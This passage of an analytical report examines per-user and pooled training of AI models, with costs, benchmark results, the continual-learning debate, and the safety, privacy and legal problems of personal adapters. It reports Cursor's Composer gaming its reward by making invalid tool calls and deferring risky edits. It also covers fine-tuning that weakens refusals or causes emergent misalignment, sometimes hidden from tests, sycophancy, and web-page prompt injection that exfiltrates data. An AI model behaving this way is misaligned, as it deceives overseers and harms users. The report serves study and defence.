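3. A rank-16 adapter for Qwen2.5-7B goes through these roughly 18,000 conversations eight times.

The team tested this on ten simulated software projects. Each had an original conversation of 50,000 to 65,000 tokens and three continuations of similar length. The 1,146 test questions covered only the original conversations, and the trained model had to answer them without notes.

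The competing method was repeated summarizing, which coding assistants use when a conversation no longer fits in the model's context window. A program shortened the text to a sixth of its length, added the next continuation, and did this three times.

| Type of question | No memory | Three summaries | Nightly training | Full original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the user likes to work | 31.8% | 62.0% | 94.3% | 91.1% |
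| Lessons from mistakes | 9.1% | 36.3% | 74.6% | 93.0% |
| Facts about the project | 7.7% | 31.5% | 78.2% | 89.3% |
| All | 11.8% | 36.8% | 80.4% | 90.1% |

Training did better in all ten projects, by 31 to 59 percentage points, so the result is very unlikely to be chance. The small sample is a problem mainly because it is so uniform. All the projects were in software, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the conversations, chose the test questions, wrote the training text and judged the answers. The training text therefore probably covered much the same facts as the test, while real users might ask about things Claude left out. The training conversations also had the same format as the test, a single question and answer.

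Repeated summarizing was also an easy method to beat. If every part of the text shrinks equally, a conversation of 60,000 tokens shrinks to 10,000, then 1,700, then 280. With about 115 questions per conversation, that leaves fewer than three tokens for each answer. The study didn't test retrieval, although ChatGPT and Claude can also search old conversations. If finding the right passage lets the model answer as well as it does with the full text, and missing it leaves the model with no memory, retrieval would match the trained model by finding the right passage for 88% of the questions.

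Training can also improve text memories. *Grounding Memory Summarization in Utility Intent* (2026) describes a system that fine-tunes both the model that writes the summaries and the model that searches them, then retrieves ten entries per question. A provider could train such a system once for all its users.

Dennis and colleagues chose eight passes because that number scored best on the test questions, which could make the result look slightly better than it is. Their results also showed that the usual way of deciding when to stop training can mislead. The average loss on the expected answers was lowest after three passes and then doubled, which normally means a model is memorizing its training data too closely, but the model's answers kept improving until the eighth pass. The rise came from a small number of tokens where the model had become almost certain of a different wording. The median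 loss kept falling as the answers improved.

The study didn't measure what the model forgot in other subjects, which is the main danger of personal training. It also avoided forgetting between nights by training a new adapter on all the conversations so far. Training on one project's text, about 240,000 tokens, took 1.5 hours on an A100. The heavy user produces that much in 12 days, so after a year, retraining on everything would take about 46 hours, too long for one chip to finish overnight.

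Dennis and colleagues put the full cost at about $5 per user per night, including Claude's work. That is more than $1,800 a year, roughly 200 times the cost of having the example model read a 20,000-token memory. Some professional users might pay this for better answers, but they would first want to see the method compared with a good search of their old conversations.

### One model that learns from everybody

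A provider can also use pooled learning, in which it collects signals from all its users and updates one shared set of weights. Cursor has done this with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. The programmer either presses a key to accept it or keeps typing.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simple reward. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, then:

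expected reward = 0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and any further edits that might follow it.

Each update requires suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release a version, see how people respond, and update it again. This took 1.5 to 2 hours per step in September 2025. Cursor's Tab model handled over 400 million requests a day, so each step could use about 25 to 33 million requests.

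The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted a 28% larger share of them. They accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the benefit was fewer interruptions. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, the number of unwanted suggestions fell by about 30%.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar system for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the agent, turns users' responses into rewards, updates all the weights and tests the result for unexpected damage. It can release a new version as often as every five hours. When Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on real users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and latency fell by 10.3%.

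These gains are modest, but they reflect what people did with the answers, which LaMP and the nightly study don't measure. They still depend on the reward matching what users want. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it couldn't get a bad score for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward in both cases.

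One person's use would rarely be enough to detect improvements this small. A common rule of thumb for comparing two versions is:

edits needed per version = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here, p is the share of edits that users keep and d is the change in that share. If users kept 80% before, a relative gain of 2.28% raises the share by 1.8 percentage points, and the comparison needs about 7,700 edits per version. Someone who receives 20 edits a day would need more than two years to receive enough for both versions. A preference strong enough to change the share by 10 points could be detected within a month, so personal feedback is useful mainly for detecting large and consistent differences.

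Pooled learning adds almost nothing to the cost of serving the model, because all users still share the same weights. New users also benefit from what the model learned before they joined.

For the same reason, this kind of training teaches general skills much better than private facts. A model may have to decide when to offer a suggestion millions of times a day, whereas the name of one programmer's database may appear in a handful of requests. Conflicting preferences are also a problem. If 70% of programmers want short comments in their code and 30% want long ones, a shared model that can't tell the two groups apart scores best by always writing short ones. A shared model that did memorize a private fact might also reveal it to someone else.

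Cursor is exploring versions for particular organizations, which would be a compromise between one model for everyone and one for each user. A company with 1,000 programmers who each receive 20 edits a day would supply the 15,400 edits in the calculation within a day. Its programmers probably also share conventions that outsiders don't. The provider would need one adapter per company, and each would be used often enough to keep on the chip.

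### Does learning on the job require new weights?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has made the best-known argument that current models lack something important because they don't learn from the people they work with. *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) compares writing instructions for a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student a note about it. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. Patel's human editors became good by noticing many small things about his taste and his audience, without anyone having to design separate training for each part of their work.

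Patel accepts that models learn within a session. When he writes an essay with one, its first suggestions are bad, but after he rewrites a few paragraphs it starts to make good ones. The model loses what it learned when the session ends. He doubts that summaries can solve this, because Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement when the reason for it was no longer in the summary. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any office job as easily as a person does.

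The nightly study supports his complaint about summaries, but it also shows that losing information in a summary is a different problem from fixed weights. The same model, with its weights unchanged, answered 90% of the questions when it had the original text. The trained model did worst on lessons from mistakes, the category closest to learning on the job. Even there, the test checked only whether its answers contained the right information, not whether it had become better at programming.

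Others think that better use of context would help a lot. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted that it would take a decade to build agents that work like employees. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, thezvi replied that models were held back more by missing context and trouble with certain tasks than by a lack of intelligence. He thought much of this could be solved quickly with some work. Miessler, in *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, argues that the limits Patel describes exist only for people who don't fully use the tools, and that Patel's hundred or so hours of tinkering were too few.

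Good evidence supports this view for facts and explicit preferences. Retrieval clearly beat adapters in one LaMP study and beat them on most tasks in the other. A note also takes effect at once and still works with the next model. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than three times its revenue for all of 2025, so a product can become much more useful to businesses without learning each customer's work in its weights. But Miessler's answer doesn't help a user who can't put the missing knowledge into words. Retrieval also became less reliable as histories grew, and an employee's useful experience grows every year.

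A third position is that companies can already teach a model a job by retraining it. For Composer 1.5, Cursor scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold and used more compute for post-training than had gone into pretraining the base model. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the later Composer 2.5 rivalled GPT-5.5 at coding and cost $0.44 per task, compared with $4.14 for Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. Pooled learning also partly answers Patel's objection that someone would have to build special training for every subtask, because real users supply both the tasks and the feedback. But it works because very many people do similar work in the same program, and a podcast with a few editors can't provide enough feedback.

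Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If he is right, changing the weights would not be enough by itself. A model could learn the correction to one paragraph and still make the same kind of mistake in the next essay.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more confident. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. They argue that the world is too complex for any model to learn in advance, so a model has to keep updating. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", and both men call synthetic data "a big mistake". Published results for language models don't support the claim about synthetic data so far, since the nightly study and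 several of the methods described earlier relied on model-written text. Sutton and Javed may still be right about agents that learn over years, which those short experiments didn't test.

In a later essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel predicted that labs would probably release an early form of continual learning in 2026, but that human-level learning might take another five to ten years. Cursor's frequent updates fit the first part of this prediction if learning from all users together counts as continual learning.

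Patel's own essays would be a good test of personal training. Suppose he writes 50 essays a year and corrects 20 paragraphs in each. That makes 1,000 corrections, as many examples as the LIMA team used to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. If each draft and its correction total 300 tokens, the year's corrections come to 300,000 tokens, too many for the example model's context window. Training on them 100 times would cost about $18. This might work well, because fine-tuning teaches style best. But the corrections contain little about what his audience likes, which his editors also learn on the job. The model would need information about how each episode was received, whether that information was stored in notes or in its weights.

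## Privacy, testing and law when each user's model differs

A model that learned Patel's taste from his corrections would also differ from the model its developer tested. Before a release, a developer tests the model at length for harmful answers, dangerous abilities and errors, and the results hold for all users because they share the same weights. If each of a billion users had a private adapter that was updated every night, the developer would have a billion models to test, and every result would be out of date a day later.

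### Harmless data can weaken safeguards

Developers train assistants to refuse requests for help with serious harm. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 138 variants of eight chat models, each fine-tuned only on ordinary, harmless data. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

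The share depended partly on chance. When the team repeated the same training with a different random seed, it typically changed by about 5 points and in one case by 26. The standard run used only 1,600 examples. If each example is 200 tokens long, the heavy user exchanges that much text with the model in 16 days.

The team also tested whether the weakened models had stopped recognizing harmful requests, and found that these models still represented the harm but acted on it less. They fitted a probe, a simple formula that classifies a request as harmful or harmless from the model's internal numbers, to each original model and applied it unchanged to the variants. At the end of the request, the probe worked as well as before in all 138 variants. But at the last token before the answer begins, the separation between harmful and harmless requests had fallen to a median of 38% of its original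 size in the weakened variants, compared with 87% in the others.

A repair may therefore not need to teach the distinction again. *SafeGene* (2026) proposes a reusable safety adapter for models that providers keep updating with user data, and reports far fewer successful attacks with no loss of accuracy on the new task. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) scores each training example by how much it weakens safety. A provider could then leave out the riskiest examples, including any harmless-looking ones that a filter for offensive text would miss.

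### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, researchers found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure program code also changed its answers to questions unrelated to programming. The model suggested violence as a way to make quick money, for example. They called this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that others have since produced it using incorrect advice and even harmless data.

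It is unclear how common the effect is. Domingues and colleagues describe it as robust across model families and sizes, but *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication that found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, mostly the largest. Measurement may explain some of the disagreement, since many studies use about 50 questions or fewer and their results depend on which model judges the answers.

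Domingues and colleagues built a larger test, EMERGE, with 3,202 items on eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. It compares each model before and after fine-tuning, leaves out questions on the subject of the training, and checks whether the model has simply become less capable. For 12 of the 13 training sets, the team also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls hardly changed, so the bad answers caused the effect, not fine-tuning itself. Models with similar overall scores misbehaved in quite different ways. However, the team trained each combination only once, so chance may account for some of the differences between models.

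The controls are reassuring for personal training, because most conversations with an assistant don't consist of bad answers. But some users write dialogue for villains or practise on faulty code, and a year of chats includes the assistant's own mistakes. If one user in 10,000 ended up with a badly altered model, a service with a billion users would have 100,000 such cases.

Known defences reduce emergent misalignment but don't remove it. Some partly hide it, so that a model passes standard tests and misbehaves only in certain contexts. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that they could use a model's internal activity on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. A provider might use such predictions to choose which questions to test most often.

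### What a provider could test instead

Having the example model write ten 200-token answers to every EMERGE item would cost about $5 at 10% utilization, not counting the cost of judging them. By comparison, one training pass over the heavy user's whole year costs $4. Testing a billion adapters once would cost $5 billion, which is far too expensive to repeat every night.

**The update procedure.** A provider can test the program that makes the adapters by running it on thousands of simulated users before using it on real ones. Some of the simulated users should be hostile or have unusual habits. Each needs several runs, because repeated runs can differ as much as they did for Cao and colleagues. The provider would have to repeat the whole test whenever it changed the base model or the training method.

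**Samples of real adapters.** Suppose a provider tests n adapters chosen at random and finds no failures. With 95% confidence:

highest plausible share of failures ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Adapters tested, none failing | Share that could still be faulty | People affected among a billion | Cost at $5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million | $1,500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million | $15,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10,000 | $1.5 million |

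Testing a sample can thus show cheaply that failures are uncommon, but it can't identify which users have a faulty model. Testing real adapters also means running private models, so the provider would need users' permission or a way to run the tests without staff seeing the answers.

**A limit on how much an adapter may change the model.** Making the adapter smaller is not enough, since researchers have produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter. The provider could compare the adapted and original models' probabilities on a fixed set of prompts and reject an update that changes them too much. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, however, the internal numbers just before the answer changed a lot even in models that kept refusing. A strict limit would therefore block a lot of harmless learning, because every useful adapter changes the model in some way.

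A limit on specific changes looks more promising. The provider could run the probe on every adapter after each update, which requires the model only to read test requests, not to answer them. The evaluation used 576 requests. At an assumed 50 tokens each, reading them would cost 0.6 cents on the example model, or about $6 million to check the adapters of a billion users once. The probe may also give early warning. In runs that ended with weaker refusals, half of the separation had typically disappeared after 25 of 200 training steps, when compliance with harmful requests had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. Each base model would need its own cut-off, because some models still refused harmful requests with less separation than others had when they failed. The probe covers harmful requests but not deception or bad advice.

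**Automatic rollback.** If an update fails a check, the provider can restore the previous adapter. Keeping seven nights of adapters takes 2.9 gigabytes per user, or about 6 cents a month at the storage price assumed earlier. Each check has to compare the adapter with the original model as well as with last night's version. If the separation shrank by 1% every night, no single update would look alarming, but the separation would halve in ten weeks.

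A provider can also keep some safeguards outside the personal model, where the user's adapter can't weaken them. If the unchanged shared model read all of the heavy user's conversations to look for harmful requests and answers, the arithmetic would cost about $1.50 a year.

### A model that agrees too much

People often like being agreed with, so a model that adapts to them may become sycophantic, putting agreement ahead of accuracy. Most of the evidence on this comes from models given information about the user in their context window.

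*Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three memory systems with five models and found that the models were more sycophantic when using these systems than when reading the plain chat history. The step that extracts memories from conversations caused much of the increase, possibly because a short note can keep a user's opinion but omit the doubts and counterarguments around it. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also linked memory profiles to more agreement, but found no increase from user context in GPT 5.1.

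The effects of personalization also depend on the assistant's role. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine frontier models and found that personalization generally made them more emotionally validating. Personalized models were more willing to challenge a user's assumptions when they acted as advisers, but gave up their own position more often when they acted as social companions. A provider that tested only requests for advice would miss the problem with companions.

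*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a check in which a model answers the same question with no profile, with the user's profile, and with the profile of a very different person. If the other person's profile raises agreement just as much as the user's, the model is reacting to the presence of a profile rather than its contents, and better knowledge of the user won't help.

There is less evidence about changes in the weights. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on warm answers raised sycophancy by 11 percentage points and made models less accurate. Personal training could easily have a similar effect if it rewarded answers the user liked. That effect would also be harder to notice, because a user can read and delete a note that they like reassurance but can't find that preference among 207 million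 adapter weights.

### What trained weights can reveal

An adapter has ample room to memorize private text, since a year of the heavy user's text would fill only about a twentieth of the example adapter's capacity. Training on the same text many times helps a model learn a fact, but it also makes the model more likely to repeat the original wording.

Experiments on memory give some idea of how much of a user's data someone could extract from a model trained on it. Anyone else with access to the nightly-trained model of Dennis and colleagues could have asked it the same questions about the user's projects and got correct answers to 80% of them. Long exact passages would be harder to extract. DeepSeek V4 Flash reached 84.9% accuracy per token with adapters written by a hypernetwork. At that rate, a model would get 50 tokens in a row right only 0.03% of the time if its errors were independent.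 Real errors cluster, so it would reproduce some passages in full. These tests measured how well models remember, and a determined attacker might extract more.

With a private adapter, the main risk is that someone else uses the assistant or steals the file. Agents add another risk, because a web page they read can contain hidden instructions to send information elsewhere. Today, a careful user can keep confidential documents out of conversations where the assistant reads unfamiliar websites, but if the assistant's weights have been trained on those documents, they are present in every conversation.

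Training a shared model on several customers' data exposes those customers to one another. If the model learned the name of one company's unreleased product, a competitor could ask about it. A competitor could also plant text to change the model's behavior for everyone else. Pooling ratings instead of text limits the risk of leaks, since a rating contains at most about one bit of information, but the model still learns from the answer that the user rated. Using a separate adapter for each customer keeps what is learned from each one separate and still allows requests to be batched.

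### Deleting what a model has learned

European data-protection law gives people a right to have their personal data deleted in many circumstances. To delete the data behind a private adapter, the provider deletes the adapter's 0.4-gigabyte file, its backups, and the conversations and paraphrases used in training. Removing a single fact takes more work. The provider has to go back to a version from before the model learned the fact, or train a new adapter on the remaining text, which costs $4 for one pass over a year of text and $430 for a hundred passes. If the fact is stored in a text memory, the user can remove it by deleting a line.

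A provider can't remove one person's data from shared weights by deleting a file, because each person's text has slightly changed the same weights. The certain method is to retrain from a copy saved before the training, leaving out that person's text. For a pooled model trained once on a year of text from a million heavy users, each retraining would cost $4.3 million. The provider could collect deletion requests and retrain monthly, for $52 million a year.

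Smaller groups reduce the cost if few people ask. With a separate adapter for every 1,000 users, retraining one group costs $4,300, so 100 requests in a month would cost at most $430,000. With 10,000 requests, nearly every group would need retraining and the saving would disappear.

Training a model to stop mentioning something is cheaper, but the information may remain in the weights. A model that no longer answers a direct question about a person may still answer an indirect one. Similarly, some defences against emergent misalignment only hid some of the bad behaviour.

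### Legal thresholds based on training compute

The law on AI models uses training compute as a rough measure of what a model can do. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives two thresholds under the EU's AI Act, and Ord describes California's:

| Training FLOP | Cost on the example's assumptions | What the threshold means |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | $140,000 | The EU normally treats a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose |
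| 10²⁵ | $14 million | The EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk |
| 10²⁶ | $140 million | California's SB 53 can apply, depending also on the developer's revenue |

Providers of general-purpose models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. For models with systemic risk, they must also test for and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights from theft. The example model, at 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is below the systemic-risk threshold, while Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra are far above it.

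The EU threshold dates from 2023 and no longer singles out the most advanced models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass it. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The EU did amend the AI Act in May 2026, postponing rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect these models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

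Someone who fine-tunes another company's model rarely takes on a provider's duties. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this normally happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model:

threshold = 6.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3 = 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

| Modification of the example model | FLOP | Share of the threshold |
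|---|---|---|
| One user's year, one pass | 3.1 × 10¹⁸ | 0.00015% |
| One user's year, 100 passes | 3.1 × 10²⁰ | 0.015% |
| A company of 1,000 heavy users, ten passes | 3.1 × 10²² | 1.5% |
| A million heavy users pooled, one pass | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 146% |

Training any single user's adapter takes far less compute than the threshold. If a customer doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. Even the lower figure is enough compute for about 11,000 training passes over a year of the heavy user's data.

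Cursor, by contrast, used 5.7 times as much compute as the base model's training, or 17 times the threshold, if 85% of Composer 2.5's compute was Cursor's own. If the 85% refers to chip time and Cursor's chips ran at a quarter of the base model's utilization, Cursor still used four times the threshold. A company above the threshold has to document only its own changes and new data.

The one-third rule doesn't help a provider that trains adapters for its own users, because the European Commission (2025) counts all later training by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must therefore keep assessing the risks as the adapters change. When a customer fine-tunes through a provider's service, control over the weights may decide who counts as the modifier. The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court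 of Justice can settle how the law applies.

It is also unclear how a regulator would count a billion small training jobs. Training each adapter takes negligible compute, but one pass for each of 1.2 million heavy users would take the example model's total past 10²⁵ FLOP. A regulator could learn little from that total about any one user's model, because no user's model would have been trained on all the other users' text.

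Training compute can also understate risk. Ord points out that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might match one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times as much computing to answer. The Commission chose one third as its threshold for modifications because it expects a modification that large to change a model significantly, but a far smaller one can change how safely the model behaves. Fine-tuning on 1,600 harmless examples was enough to weaken refusals.
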